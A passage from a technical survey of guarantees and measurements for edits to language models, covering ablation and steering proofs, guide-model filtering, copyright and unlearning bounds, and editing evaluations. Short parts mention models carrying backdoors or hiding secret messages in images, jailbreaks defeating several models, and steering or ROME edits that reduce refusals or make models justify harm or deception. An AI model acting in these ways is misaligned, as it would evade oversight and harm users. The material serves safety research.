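|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 51.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 43.5% | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 0.8% | 41.1% | 90.9% |

CROWN could prove almost nothing by the second layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues' method does better because it tracks how queries and keys vary together. Beyond the first layer, however, their reported results rely on an error term that they estimate from samples and multiply by a safety factor, so the results aren't proofs for every input. Attacks found no false certificate in 450 trials. The method also took about 45 minutes per sample on GPT-2 medium.

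A proof about an edit would have the same difficulty because it has to bound every layer between the edit and the output. Uddin and colleagues leave pretrained language models to future work.

### Ablation and steering compared

Steering a small network can also remove a skill. Proposition 4 of Uddin and colleagues compares this with ablation in networks with one hidden layer. Suppose steering subtracts an amount s, called the dose, from the input of each ReLU in a chosen set. A neuron whose input was z now returns ReLU(z − s), whereas an ablated neuron returns zero. All other neurons behave the same way under both edits, so

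steered score = ablated score + sum over the chosen neurons of weight × ReLU(z − s).

In the earlier network, steering only u with dose s leaves 2 × ReLU(x + y − 0.5 − s). Since x + y − 0.5 never exceeds 1.5, any dose of at least 1.5 has exactly the same effect as ablation. If both inputs lie between 0.6 and 0.9, a dose of 0.8 is enough to remove the skill. Widening both ranges by 0.05 at each end raises the required dose to 0.9.

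A larger dose can also bring a skill back. In one of the paper's examples, three neurons always receive inputs of 1, 2 and 3, and the score is 4 × first − 4 × second + 2 × third − 1.

| Dose | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A dose of 1 removes the skill by silencing the first neuron. Increasing the dose to 2 also silences the second neuron, which had been lowering the score, so the skill returns. This can't happen if no steered neuron has a negative weight on the score. Without that condition, a proof at one dose doesn't cover higher doses unless that dose already silences every steered neuron.

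### Side effects on the other skill

Proposition 4 also shows that if none of the steered neurons has any weight on B's score, steering leaves that score exactly the same on every input, at every dose. The same is true of ablation.

If some steered neurons affect B, B's score changes in proportion to the dose until the first steered neuron switches on or off. The slope depends on the input, because only neurons that are on contribute to it. Suppose B's score is 0.5p − 0.1, and the neuron p equals 2 on some input. Each unit of dose subtracted from p lowers the score by 0.5, so the score falls from 0.9 to zero at a dose of 1.8, and skill B is lost. At a dose of 2, p switches off, and the score stays at −0.1 for any higher dose. If the constant were +0.1, the score would level off at +0.1 and B would survive any dose.

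Uddin and colleagues tested a common kind of steering on the toy network with separate skills. The steering vector was the difference between two average activations, so it also changed neurons that skill B uses. B's certified radius fell from 0.0996 without steering to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and 0.0656 at a dose of 16. The last figure means that the point at which the network recognises skill B had moved by about 0.034. At a high enough dose, preservation failed completely. The radius fell almost linearly with dose, but this was measured, not proved, because the proposition covers only the score on each input.

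Steering that pushed down only the neurons responsible for A left B's radius unchanged, just as ablation did. The damage in the toy network therefore came from which neurons the vector affected, not from steering itself. On the gate transformer, no tested dose both removed A and preserved B. Proposition 4 doesn't explain this result, since it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

They also clamped features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations using a few features at a time. Skill A was spread over three features. Clamping all three provably removed A but left B with a radius of 0.064, compared with 0.100 after ablation in the same model.

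### Removal and independence

A score can stay below zero and still depend on the input that the edit was meant to block. Suppose the edited score is 0.3x − 0.5, where x is between 0 and 1. The score is negative for every x, so the skill is absent, but the score still increases with x. If a later change to the model added 0.4 to the score, the skill would return whenever x exceeded 1/3.

Uddin and colleagues therefore calculate a "certified influence", the largest change in the score that the forbidden input can cause while everything else stays fixed. The solver takes two copies of the edited network, with inputs that may differ only in the forbidden part, and checks whether the two scores can differ by more than a given amount. Bisection then finds the smallest limit on the difference that the solver can prove. In the example above, the influence is 0.3.

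In the toy network with separate skills, ablation reduced the influence from 22 to less than 0.001. In a deliberately entangled network, ablation reduced the influence only from 63 to 10, although the solver had certified that the skill was removed. That network still responds strongly to the forbidden input, but not strongly enough to make the score positive.

In the gate transformer, the forbidden tokens had exactly zero influence on the score, and this held at higher noise levels than removal did. Above a radius of 0.0156, noise in the embeddings can push the score above zero, but changing the forbidden tokens still doesn't affect it. Zero influence alone doesn't show that the skill is gone, because a score stuck at +1 would also have zero influence. A developer who wants the skill to be both absent and hard to restore would need to prove both removal and zero influence.

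### Proofs about unedited models

Most other proofs in this area describe a model but not the effects of editing it. For example, Gross and colleagues prove claims about a transformer's accuracy. To save computation, they replace the parts of the model they don't understand with the worst values those parts could take. They also show that the transformer must be right on a sequence of four different numbers if it is right on certain sequences of the same length that use at most three of those numbers.

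Their calculation gives a valid lower bound for any weights in the same architecture. A developer could rerun it on an edited model to prove that average accuracy on a task remains high, though the bound might be loose if the edit changed the mechanism. To prove that the edit removed a skill, the developer would need an upper bound on accuracy. The method is also difficult to scale, because small unexplained errors in several matrices can multiply into a vacuous bound. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have extended the approach to modular addition and more general group operations, but writing the proofs by hand remains the main obstacle for larger models.

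*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closer to a guarantee about edits. Its algorithms look for a circuit, a small part of a network that gives nearly the same outputs as the whole when everything else is fixed at constant values. Fixing the rest is a large ablation, so the proof limits how much that edit can change the outputs over a region of inputs. When the algorithm tested circuits only on sampled inputs, 9.5% to 46.5% of them, depending on the image task, stayed within the limit throughout the region. When a verifier checked each step, all of them did, and the circuits were only slightly larger. For one set of photos, verification increased the search time from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes per circuit.

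The paper also defines a "blocking set", a group of components without which no circuit can match the original model. Removing such a group guarantees a mismatch on at least one input in the region, which is weaker than removing a skill, because the skill would have to be absent on every input in the region.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the circuit found for a concept stays the same when the dataset used to find it changes slightly. This helps a developer who worries that a circuit reflects a few odd examples, but it doesn't show what ablating the circuit would do.

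Edits that clamp autoencoder features depend on the same features staying active when a user rewords a request. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this for an autoencoder on GPT-2's layer 6 activations. They could prove that two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features stay in the top 20 across a region built from reworded versions of the sentence, but they could not prove this for the rest. They built these regions separately at each layer, because current verifiers cannot follow a region of inputs through the whole model.

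*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gives exact proofs at the size of GPT-2, after rebuilding part of the model. The task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani removed layer normalisation, replaced the learned way that two attention heads choose tokens with short programs, and froze all weights outside those heads. The final circuit uses one of these heads and has three connections. It provably gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, even if every number in the final vector changes by up to 0.01. The proof covers the rebuilt circuit on those prompts, not the original model.

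Somani also proved that each connection is necessary, meaning that cutting it changes the circuit's answer on 640 of the prompts. But cutting a circuit's connections doesn't necessarily remove the skill from the whole model. Before installing the programs, Somani ablated the two attention heads, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly because other components could do the same job. Ablating the entire circuit selected at that stage reduced correct answers to 710, close to the 640 expected from guessing.

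## What can be guaranteed by comparison with a second model?

Proofs that follow a computation layer by layer have so far worked only for small networks. A developer can avoid this analysis by comparing a large model's output probabilities with those of a second model that rarely produces the unwanted material because it was never trained on that material. If the developer can prove that the large model is never much more likely than the second model to give any particular answer, then the large model will also rarely produce the unwanted material. Such bounds can hold for every prompt and for models of any size.

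### Filtering answers with a guide model

The method in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, called VALID, combines a large model L with a small guide model G that has trained only on the permitted topic. It handles a prompt x as follows:

1. L samples an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The filter computes L(y | x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide writes the same text without seeing the prompt.
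3. If L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), where k is a chosen threshold, the system returns the answer.
4. If not, L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

For every prompt, it follows that

probability of returning y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

To see why, take any prompt x and any answer y. If y fails the test, the system never returns it. If y passes, each attempt produces it with probability L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). There are at most T attempts, so the system returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). This bound doesn't depend on x, so rewording the prompt can't raise it.

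With N = 50, k = 2 and T = 1, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × G(y):

| Guide's probability per token | G(y) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.25 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1 |
| 0.3 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 9,000 |

The last bound is vacuous. A developer wants this for text on the permitted topic, because the guarantee should restrict only text on other topics.

The filter also makes attacks harder. Suppose it rejects "The cow drinks milk" as an answer to "What does a cow drink?". Ordering the model to repeat the sentence makes L(y | x) larger, so the filter rejects it again. An attacker has to find a prompt that makes the answer less likely, such as "Which animal drinks milk?", and then hope that L still gives it.

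The proof of the bound assumes nothing about L, so unlike a repair proof, it still holds after any retraining of L. The only requirement is that the filter use the same probabilities that L samples from.

### What the filter costs

In the medical test, L was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. The guide was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, and then on some of L's answers. The out-of-domain answers came from a general-knowledge dataset. The paper also tested guides for Shakespeare's plays and for computer science news. In all three tests, 95% of out-of-domain answers had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰ when k was set so that the filter rejected 10% of in-domain answers.

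A developer can also choose the bound first and then measure the loss in accuracy. Without the filter, the medical model scored 73.4% on PubMedQA's test questions. The researchers then counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer written out in full. The score was 66.7% when every out-of-domain answer in the dataset had a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% when the bounds were at most 10⁻¹⁰.

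Results were much worse on medical questions from another benchmark, MMLU, which differ from the guide's training data. The score was 37.1% with a limit of 1, which rules nothing out, and 14.1% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

With five attempts instead of one, the filter wrongly refused about half as many in-domain requests when k was above 2, while the bound rose only fivefold.

### One answer or a whole topic

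Each bound applies to one exact wording. A service that handles 10 requests per second receives about 315 million a year, so an answer with a bound of 10⁻⁹ should appear less than once a year on average. But a forbidden topic has many possible answers, and their bounds add up. A text with 34 places where either of two words would fit has about 17 billion versions. If each version has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on producing any of them is about 1.7, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

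Adding up the bounds for all forbidden answers of N tokens gives 2^(kN) × T times the probability that the guide generates any of them. In the 50-token example, this sum is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the guide's total probability is below about 10⁻³⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling from the guide. The paper calls the sum intractable and instead certifies the largest bound in a finite dataset of out-of-domain answers, so the certificate holds for every prompt but only for the answers in that dataset.

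The factor 2^(kN) grows with length because the filter's threshold does. A fixed threshold would avoid this growth but would reject most long answers, even good ones, because differences in probability multiply across tokens. If L gives every token twice the guide's probability, the ratio of their probabilities for the whole text is 2 after one token and 2⁵⁰ after 50.

The guide also doesn't take context into account. A guide for tax advice may accept "Once a year" as an answer to "How often should I shower?" because it would be a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns. A small guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The filter can therefore keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine, but it can't ensure that the advice is right.

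### Comparison with a model that never saw the work

VALID adapts a method for preventing copyright infringement. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work and every prompt, it gives no answer more than 2^k times as often as a "safe" model trained without that work. Here the factor doesn't depend on the answer's length, so it carries over to any set of answers:

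probability of copying the work ≤ 2^k × probability that the safe model copies it.

To build such a model, they split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For every possible answer, they take the smaller of the two models' probabilities. They then divide each of these values by their total, Z, so that the results sum to 1. In the example below, each model recites one novel from its training data with probability 1/2, and the two models agree on everything else.

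| Answer | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novel B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All other answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The combined model never recites either novel. Other answers become twice as likely, so k is 1. In general, k is at most log₂(1/Z), which is small when the two models mostly agree.

The guarantee fails if copies or long quotations of a work appear in both halves. If a work can appear in up to m training examples, the method needs m + 1 separate parts. The bound is also weak when the safe model is likely to copy, for example because the user has pasted the work into the prompt.

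Vyas and colleagues also describe a filter that samples from a model trained on all the data and rejects any answer whose probability is more than 2^k times that under either half-model. They tested it on an image generator whose training data included many copies of two pictures. With k = 500, it rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy. The guarantee allows an image to be about 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as under a safe model, but they estimate that a safe model would generate any particular image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. The bound would therefore still be below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, though this figure applies only to exact copies.

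### Combining answers to many prompts

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. One reason is that k can vary between prompts. Suppose a user describes the plot of novel A without quoting it. The first model always outputs the novel, and the second does so one time in a billion. The novel is the only answer that both models can give. Its smaller probability, 10⁻⁹, is also the total, so dividing by the total gives 1, and the combined model outputs the novel every time. The theorem still holds, but k is about 30 for this prompt, which allows a billionfold increase. Cohen's proof relies on an artificial training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, so it doesn't show that ordinary models fail in this way.

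Fixing k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because a bound on each response doesn't limit what a user can learn by combining many responses. For example, if the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip and k is 0.1, the real model can give the correct bit of a training text with probability 0.5 × 2^0.1, or 53.6%. A user who asks for the same bit about 1,050 times and takes the majority answer will be right 99% of the time, and can do the same for every other bit.

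### Staying close to a safe model at every token

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) compare Llama 3.1 70B with a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, they choose the distribution closest to Llama's whose KL divergence from the small model's stays within a budget. This distribution is obtained by taking a weighted average of the two models' logits. By the chain rule, the token budgets add up to a limit on the divergence for the whole answer, and any unused budget carries over to later tokens.

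The large model copied more from 16 novels than the small one did. Among settings that removed at least 75% of this extra copying, the best scores were 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 0.09 and 3.0 for the small model. Generating text took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

For rare outcomes, a limit on KL divergence is again weaker than a limit on every ratio. For example, a total KL budget of 20, in natural logarithms, would alone still allow the combined system to write a passage about 9% of the time even if the small model would write it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If no answer could be more than e²⁰ times as likely as under the small model, the combined system's probability would be at most 5 × 10⁻⁹². For most passages, the caps on individual tokens rule out more than the overall KL limit does. He and colleagues also derive a version that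 bounds every ratio, which produced more fluent but less factual text for the same reduction in copying.

### When nobody knows which model is safe

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some of a group of models are safe, without knowing which. With three models, two of them safe, their method picks a model at random, samples an answer and computes its probability under all three. It accepts the answer with probability

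average of the two smallest probabilities / average of all three.

| Answer | Probabilities under the three models | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Likely under all three | 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 | 83% |
| Likely under one only | 0.001, 0.001, 0.9 | 0.3% |

If the algorithm rejects an answer, it starts again, and it abstains after R rounds without accepting one. In each round, the chance of sampling and accepting a given answer equals the average of the two smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the answer's average probability under the two safe models, whichever those are. Over R rounds, the chance of an unsafe answer is therefore at most R times the average chance of one from the two safest models. The proof holds for every prompt and for any set of answers counted as unsafe, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

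Consensus sampling is meant for dangers that inspection can't reveal, such as secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking images. One experiment used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every image. Choosing a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the malicious source gave its own images a probability of 1, which made it stand out.

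Abstention is rare only if the safe models often agree. Their overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each answer. If the overlap is at least 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds. Bringing this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times that of the safe models. For long texts, the overlap can be so small that the method almost always abstains. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a version that never abstains and again assumes more safe models than unsafe ones. But Kalai and colleagues prove that without abstention, no method can guarantee a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models, where Z is the chance that a round accepts an answer.

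A group of models can protect against a backdoor planted in one of them, but offers little protection against a jailbreak that works on all of them, because even the safest models are then unsafe.

### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning compares the weights of two models instead of their individual responses. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, start with a trained model and a list of training examples to forget. Their standard is a reference procedure that never uses those examples. For every set S of possible models, they require that

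P(edited model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(reference model is in S) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Since a model's answers depend only on its weights and on chance, the same limit applies to its answers to any series of prompts, even if the user chooses each prompt after seeing the previous answers. Asking many questions therefore doesn't weaken this guarantee.

Suppose ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵, and the reference model would reveal a person's phone number with probability one in a million. The edited model reveals it with probability at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵, or about 13 in a million. These probabilities are averaged over the randomness of the editing procedure. A developer releases only one of the models the procedure could have produced, and the guarantee doesn't prove that this particular model stays within the bound.

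The guarantee also only compares the edited model with the reference model, so it doesn't ensure good behaviour. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer half the time, because it could learn the answer from the remaining data, the guarantee allows the edited model to give it up to 82% of the time.

To meet the requirement, Koloskova and colleagues first limit the length of the weight vector, so that the original model and one trained without the examples can't be too far apart. They then fine-tune on the remaining data, limiting the size of each gradient and adding random noise at every step. The noise gradually hides which of the two models the process started from. The reference model is trained without the examples and then put through the same noisy steps. Once the guarantee holds, the developer can continue ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data without weakening it.

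The method was tested by removing the influence of a random 10% of the training data from two small image classifiers, with about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters. In the plotted run for the larger classifier, adding noise to the weights reduced accuracy almost to zero, but fine-tuning restored it. The larger classifier reached 50% accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 when trained from scratch. The savings were smaller on a harder task with a pretrained network, where the method needed 32 passes and retraining needed 34. Because the method adds noise to every weight, it is harder to use on models with very many parameters. It also removes only the influence of particular examples, so the model may still learn the same concept from other examples.

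### Deleting a separately trained part

Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data meets the definition exactly, with ε and δ both zero. Developers can get an equally exact result with little computation if they keep the data's influence in a separate part of the model from the start. For instance, they could train a base model without the data, freeze it, and train an additional module on the data. Deleting the module restores the base model, so every output probability on every prompt is the same as it was before the module was added. The two half-models of Vyas and colleagues also allow this, since discarding one leaves a model trained without the discarded model's half of the data.

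The same reasoning applies to a system that looks up documents in a data store. Once a document is deleted, the system behaves exactly like one that never had it, as long as the language model didn't train on the document and no summary, search index or cached answer still contains information from it. Similarly, the guarantee for a removed module fails if developers updated the base model while the module was attached, or trained another part on answers the module helped produce.

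These conditions concern how developers built the system, so they have to be checked against training records rather than the model's answers. Even when they hold, the base model keeps any skill it already had. Similarly, an ordinary transformer keeps its existing skills when developers remove sense vectors they had added to it.

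## How are side effects measured where no proof exists?

Deleting a separately trained module provably undoes its effects, but most edits to large language models change weights or activations that every prompt uses. No useful guarantee covers those edits for all inputs, so developers measure side effects by running the original and edited models on the same sample of prompts and comparing the results.

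### The standard measures

In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues required that an edit reliably produce the chosen answer and leave other answers alone. They measured damage as "drawdown", the change in the error rate on a test set. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, added a test on paraphrases. If an edit teaches a model who the prime minister of the UK is, the model should also correctly answer "Who is the UK PM?"

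Evaluations now usually report three scores, which Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, define as follows:

reliability = share of the new answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly on the edited prompts

generalisation = the same share on paraphrases

locality = share of tokens on unrelated prompts where the model's top choice is the same as before the edit

Drawdown doesn't capture changes that cancel out. An edit that corrects 5% of the test answers and makes another 5% wrong has a drawdown of zero. Locality counts those changes but not ones that leave the top choice in place. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 40% and no other token overtakes it, locality stays at 100%. Mitchell and colleagues instead define locality by the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, which would reflect the drop.

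The scores also depend on which prompts count as unrelated. Mitchell and colleagues draw these prompts at random, so the prompts rarely test the facts closest to the edit. In one of their examples, they edited a small model to name Mexico's president, and it then gave the same name for the vice president. At best, a locality score estimates how often an edit changes the model's predictions on prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.

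### Comparing with a reference answer

Many evaluations check the edited model's answers to unrelated questions against the dataset's reference answers, rather than against the original model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 such questions from ZsRE, a common editing dataset. The unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the reference answer on only about 33% of them, so on the rest it had no correct answer for an edit to preserve.

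Exact matching is too strict because it rejects correct answers with different wording, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when Llama 3 agreed with the reference answer, it used the same wording only 0.5% of the time. Many evaluations therefore use teacher forcing, which scores each token after giving the model the correct earlier tokens. Suppose each word is one token and the model would have answered "Illinois Institute of Technology". The test marks the first token wrong and replaces it with "Massachusetts". The model then predicts the other three tokens correctly and scores 75% for a wrong answer. On questions where the unedited model disagreed with the reference answer, it scored 37.6% on average under teacher forcing.

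Another common test checks only whether the old answer remains more likely than the edit's new one. If the old answer's probability fell from 60% to 2% while the new one's stayed at 1%, the fact would count as preserved. Jeong and colleagues measured how often unrelated predictions switch to the new answer. On unrelated ZsRE prompts, one version of their method changed the top choice for 49% of tokens, but only 0.09% of tokens switched to one from the new answer. On CounterFact, the top choice changed for 98% of tokens, and 19% switched to one from the new answer.

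Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answer.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits under more realistic conditions. For each question that Llama-2 7B had answered wrongly, they edited a fresh copy of the original model to teach it the answer. They then put instructions before the question and let the model write until it stopped, without supplying any correct tokens. A second language model judged the answers. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

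ROME's success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5%, and GRACE's from 98.3% to 1.2%. GRACE failed mainly because the edited model added false information after the correct answer. The usual test cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer, so it can't detect this side effect. The choice of questions was not the main cause of the gap, since average success on ZsRE across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when only the testing conditions changed.

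When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits to the same model, average success dropped to about 10%.

More realistic testing doesn't always lower the score. Jeong and colleagues' editing method, KLOD, still succeeded on 99.6% of 500 CounterFact prompts when the model wrote its own answers. However, almost 99% of the new answers in their CounterFact sample are a single token long, and for these, teacher forcing has no earlier answer tokens to supply.

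### Damage from many edits

Jeong and colleagues also made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B with several methods. One method, LocFT-BF, fine-tunes a single weight matrix on all the edits together. KLOD does the same, but stops raising a new answer's probability once that probability reaches 85%, and penalises changes to the relative probabilities of all other tokens. In the table, general ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, question answering, sentiment and translation.

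| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1% |
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5% |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 60.8% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |

In Fang and colleagues' own tests, AlphaEdit preserved Llama 3's general ability after the same number of edits, but here it removed more than half of it. The benchmarks differed, and the settings may have too, so a claim that an edit preserves general ability should name the tasks. The damage can also come early, as on Qwen2.5 7B, where AlphaEdit reduced general ability from 54.8% to 19.7% after only 500 edits.

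General benchmarks can also miss large changes. UltraEdit, which calculates weight changes directly instead of training the model, lowered the general ability score by only 1.3 points but changed about 94% of predictions on unrelated prompts. With 3,000 ZsRE edits, LocFT-BF left the benchmark average at 62.1% but changed 49% of predictions on unrelated prompts.

Locality keeps falling as edits accumulate. On ZsRE, KLOD's locality fell from 86% after 3,000 edits to about 60% after 150,000, while LocFT-BF's fell from 51% to about 30%.

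These scores work well for comparing methods because every method is tested on the same edits and prompts. When Jeong and colleagues trained each model three times on CounterFact, KLOD's locality averaged 46.5% and LocFT-BF's 1.9%, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. But the ranking can depend on the measure. On Qwen2.5 7B, UltraEdit changed the model's predictions within unrelated prompts less than KLOD did, but it changed the predicted answers more.

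### Caps on the average loss

A method can score well on reliability by damaging the rest of the model. To prevent this, Hewitt and colleagues compare only edited models that satisfy

average loss after the edit ≤ (1 + ε) × average loss before

on a sample of general text. They call the set of models within this limit a "degradation ball", and they use values of ε from 0.1% down to 0.001%.

The loss on a token is −ln of the probability the model gave it. A model with a perplexity of 20 has an average loss of about 3, so the strictest cap allows an average rise of 0.00003. But the rise may be concentrated on a few tokens. For example, the loss could rise by 10 on those tokens, making each about 22,000 times less likely, and stay the same on all others.

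| Cap | Allowed rise in average loss | Tokens that could become 22,000 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003 | 300 in a million |
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | 30 in a million |
| 0.001% | 0.00003 | 3 in a million |

Even the strictest cap allows an edit to damage predictions on 3,000 tokens in every billion. If those tokens are scattered at random, a test corpus of 100,000 tokens has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. The damage could be more widespread if the edit improved predictions elsewhere, because the cap limits only the net change.

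Jeong and colleagues compared KLOD's predictions with the original model's on edited prompts and paraphrases, leaving out the new answer itself. The changes were uneven, with a KL divergence that averaged 0.36 but exceeded 3.1 in the worst 1% of cases.

### Hard negatives

Hewitt and colleagues also test "hard negatives", texts that resemble the edit but where it should not apply, such as the passages about non-capital cities mentioned earlier. For an edit that balances "he" and "she" for nurses, they use a passage that has already given a particular nurse's pronoun.

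These tests revealed damage that the cap on average loss had allowed. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues edited a Backpack's sense vectors to make stereotypes about groups of people less likely, and used definitions of those groups as the hard negatives. Under the 0.1% cap, the loss on these definitions rose about 14%, from 51.9 to 59.1. This loss covers a whole definition, so a rise of 7.2 makes the correct text about 1,300 times less likely. Training all the weights under the same cap raised the loss by only 0.1, but was much less effective against the stereotypes.

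Hard negatives detect only the kinds of spillover their designers thought to test. On passages with a known pronoun, for instance, the same kind of edit caused no measurable harm under any of the caps.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

Ong and colleagues looked for side effects of steering across a fixed list of 67 behaviours. They steered each behaviour at five strengths, using prompts from six settings such as coding and emotional support. A separate language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a line to the scores to estimate how much steering the first changes the second. The resulting cross-effect matrix took about 128,000 responses per model. They kept only the 47 to 52 steering vectors per model that reliably changed the intended behaviour.

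Between 33% and 50% of pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering tended to make responses either more elaborate or more terse, and this one pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix.

The effects were often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare steering vectors, is the same in both directions, so it can't predict opposite effects. The best similarity measure tested explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

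They then tried to forecast the effects without steering the model:

predicted effect of steering A on B = r · (Wv)

Here v is the steering vector for A. The matrix W, learned from ordinary responses, estimates how a change at the steered layer affects the activations a few layers later. r is a linear probe that scores behaviour B from those later activations. Swapping A and B changes both v and r, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs.

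The forecasts can help developers decide what to test first, but they are sometimes wrong. Among the top tenth of predicted effects, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. They were less useful for predicting size. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change under steering identified the largest effects better, but that ranking requires steering experiments.

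Steering towards a harmless goal, such as a particular output style, can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, according to earlier studies cited by Ong and colleagues. Some developers check for this risk by measuring how similar a steering vector is to the model's "refusal direction". In Ong and colleagues' tests, that similarity did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal, so low similarity is not evidence that the steering is safe.

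### Searching for unexpected side effects

A fixed list of behaviours can't reveal a side effect that nobody put on it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to propose and test possible differences:

1. The original and edited models answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
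2. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from one group and describes how the two models differ.
3. Another language model uses this description to score new answers without knowing which model wrote them.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores distinguish the two models, with a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

In a test of the method, one copy of a model was secretly instructed to adopt a personality trait. The method identified the trait in all four runs for each of 36 traits. It was then applied to three real changes: training on another model's reasoning, ten ROME edits, and an attempt to make a model forget *Harry Potter*. The table shows the average number of confirmed differences over three runs.

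| Change | Personality and values (135 tested) | Descriptions of people and groups (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting *Harry Potter* | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ROME edits were meant to change ten separate facts in Llama 3 8B. The edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union and described entertainers as political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so that edit's effect had probably spread. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard yes-or-no test of the same model had shown almost no change.

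The reasoning training also had an unexpected benefit, since the trained model rejected harm and supported human oversight more consistently.

A confirmed difference can disprove a claim that an edit has no side effects. But confirmation only means that the description helps tell the models apart, and parts of it may be wrong. The 5% limit also allows about two false discoveries among the 41 differences in the personality test after the ROME edits.

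Finding no difference is weaker evidence. Trying to make the model forget *Harry Potter* caused no confirmed changes in its personality or values, but the model left more answers blank and made more factual errors on prompts about people and groups. Pope and colleagues note that their method examines typical responses, so it may miss rare failures and failures that appear only when someone deliberately looks for them.

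## What would such guarantees need before they could support a safety claim?

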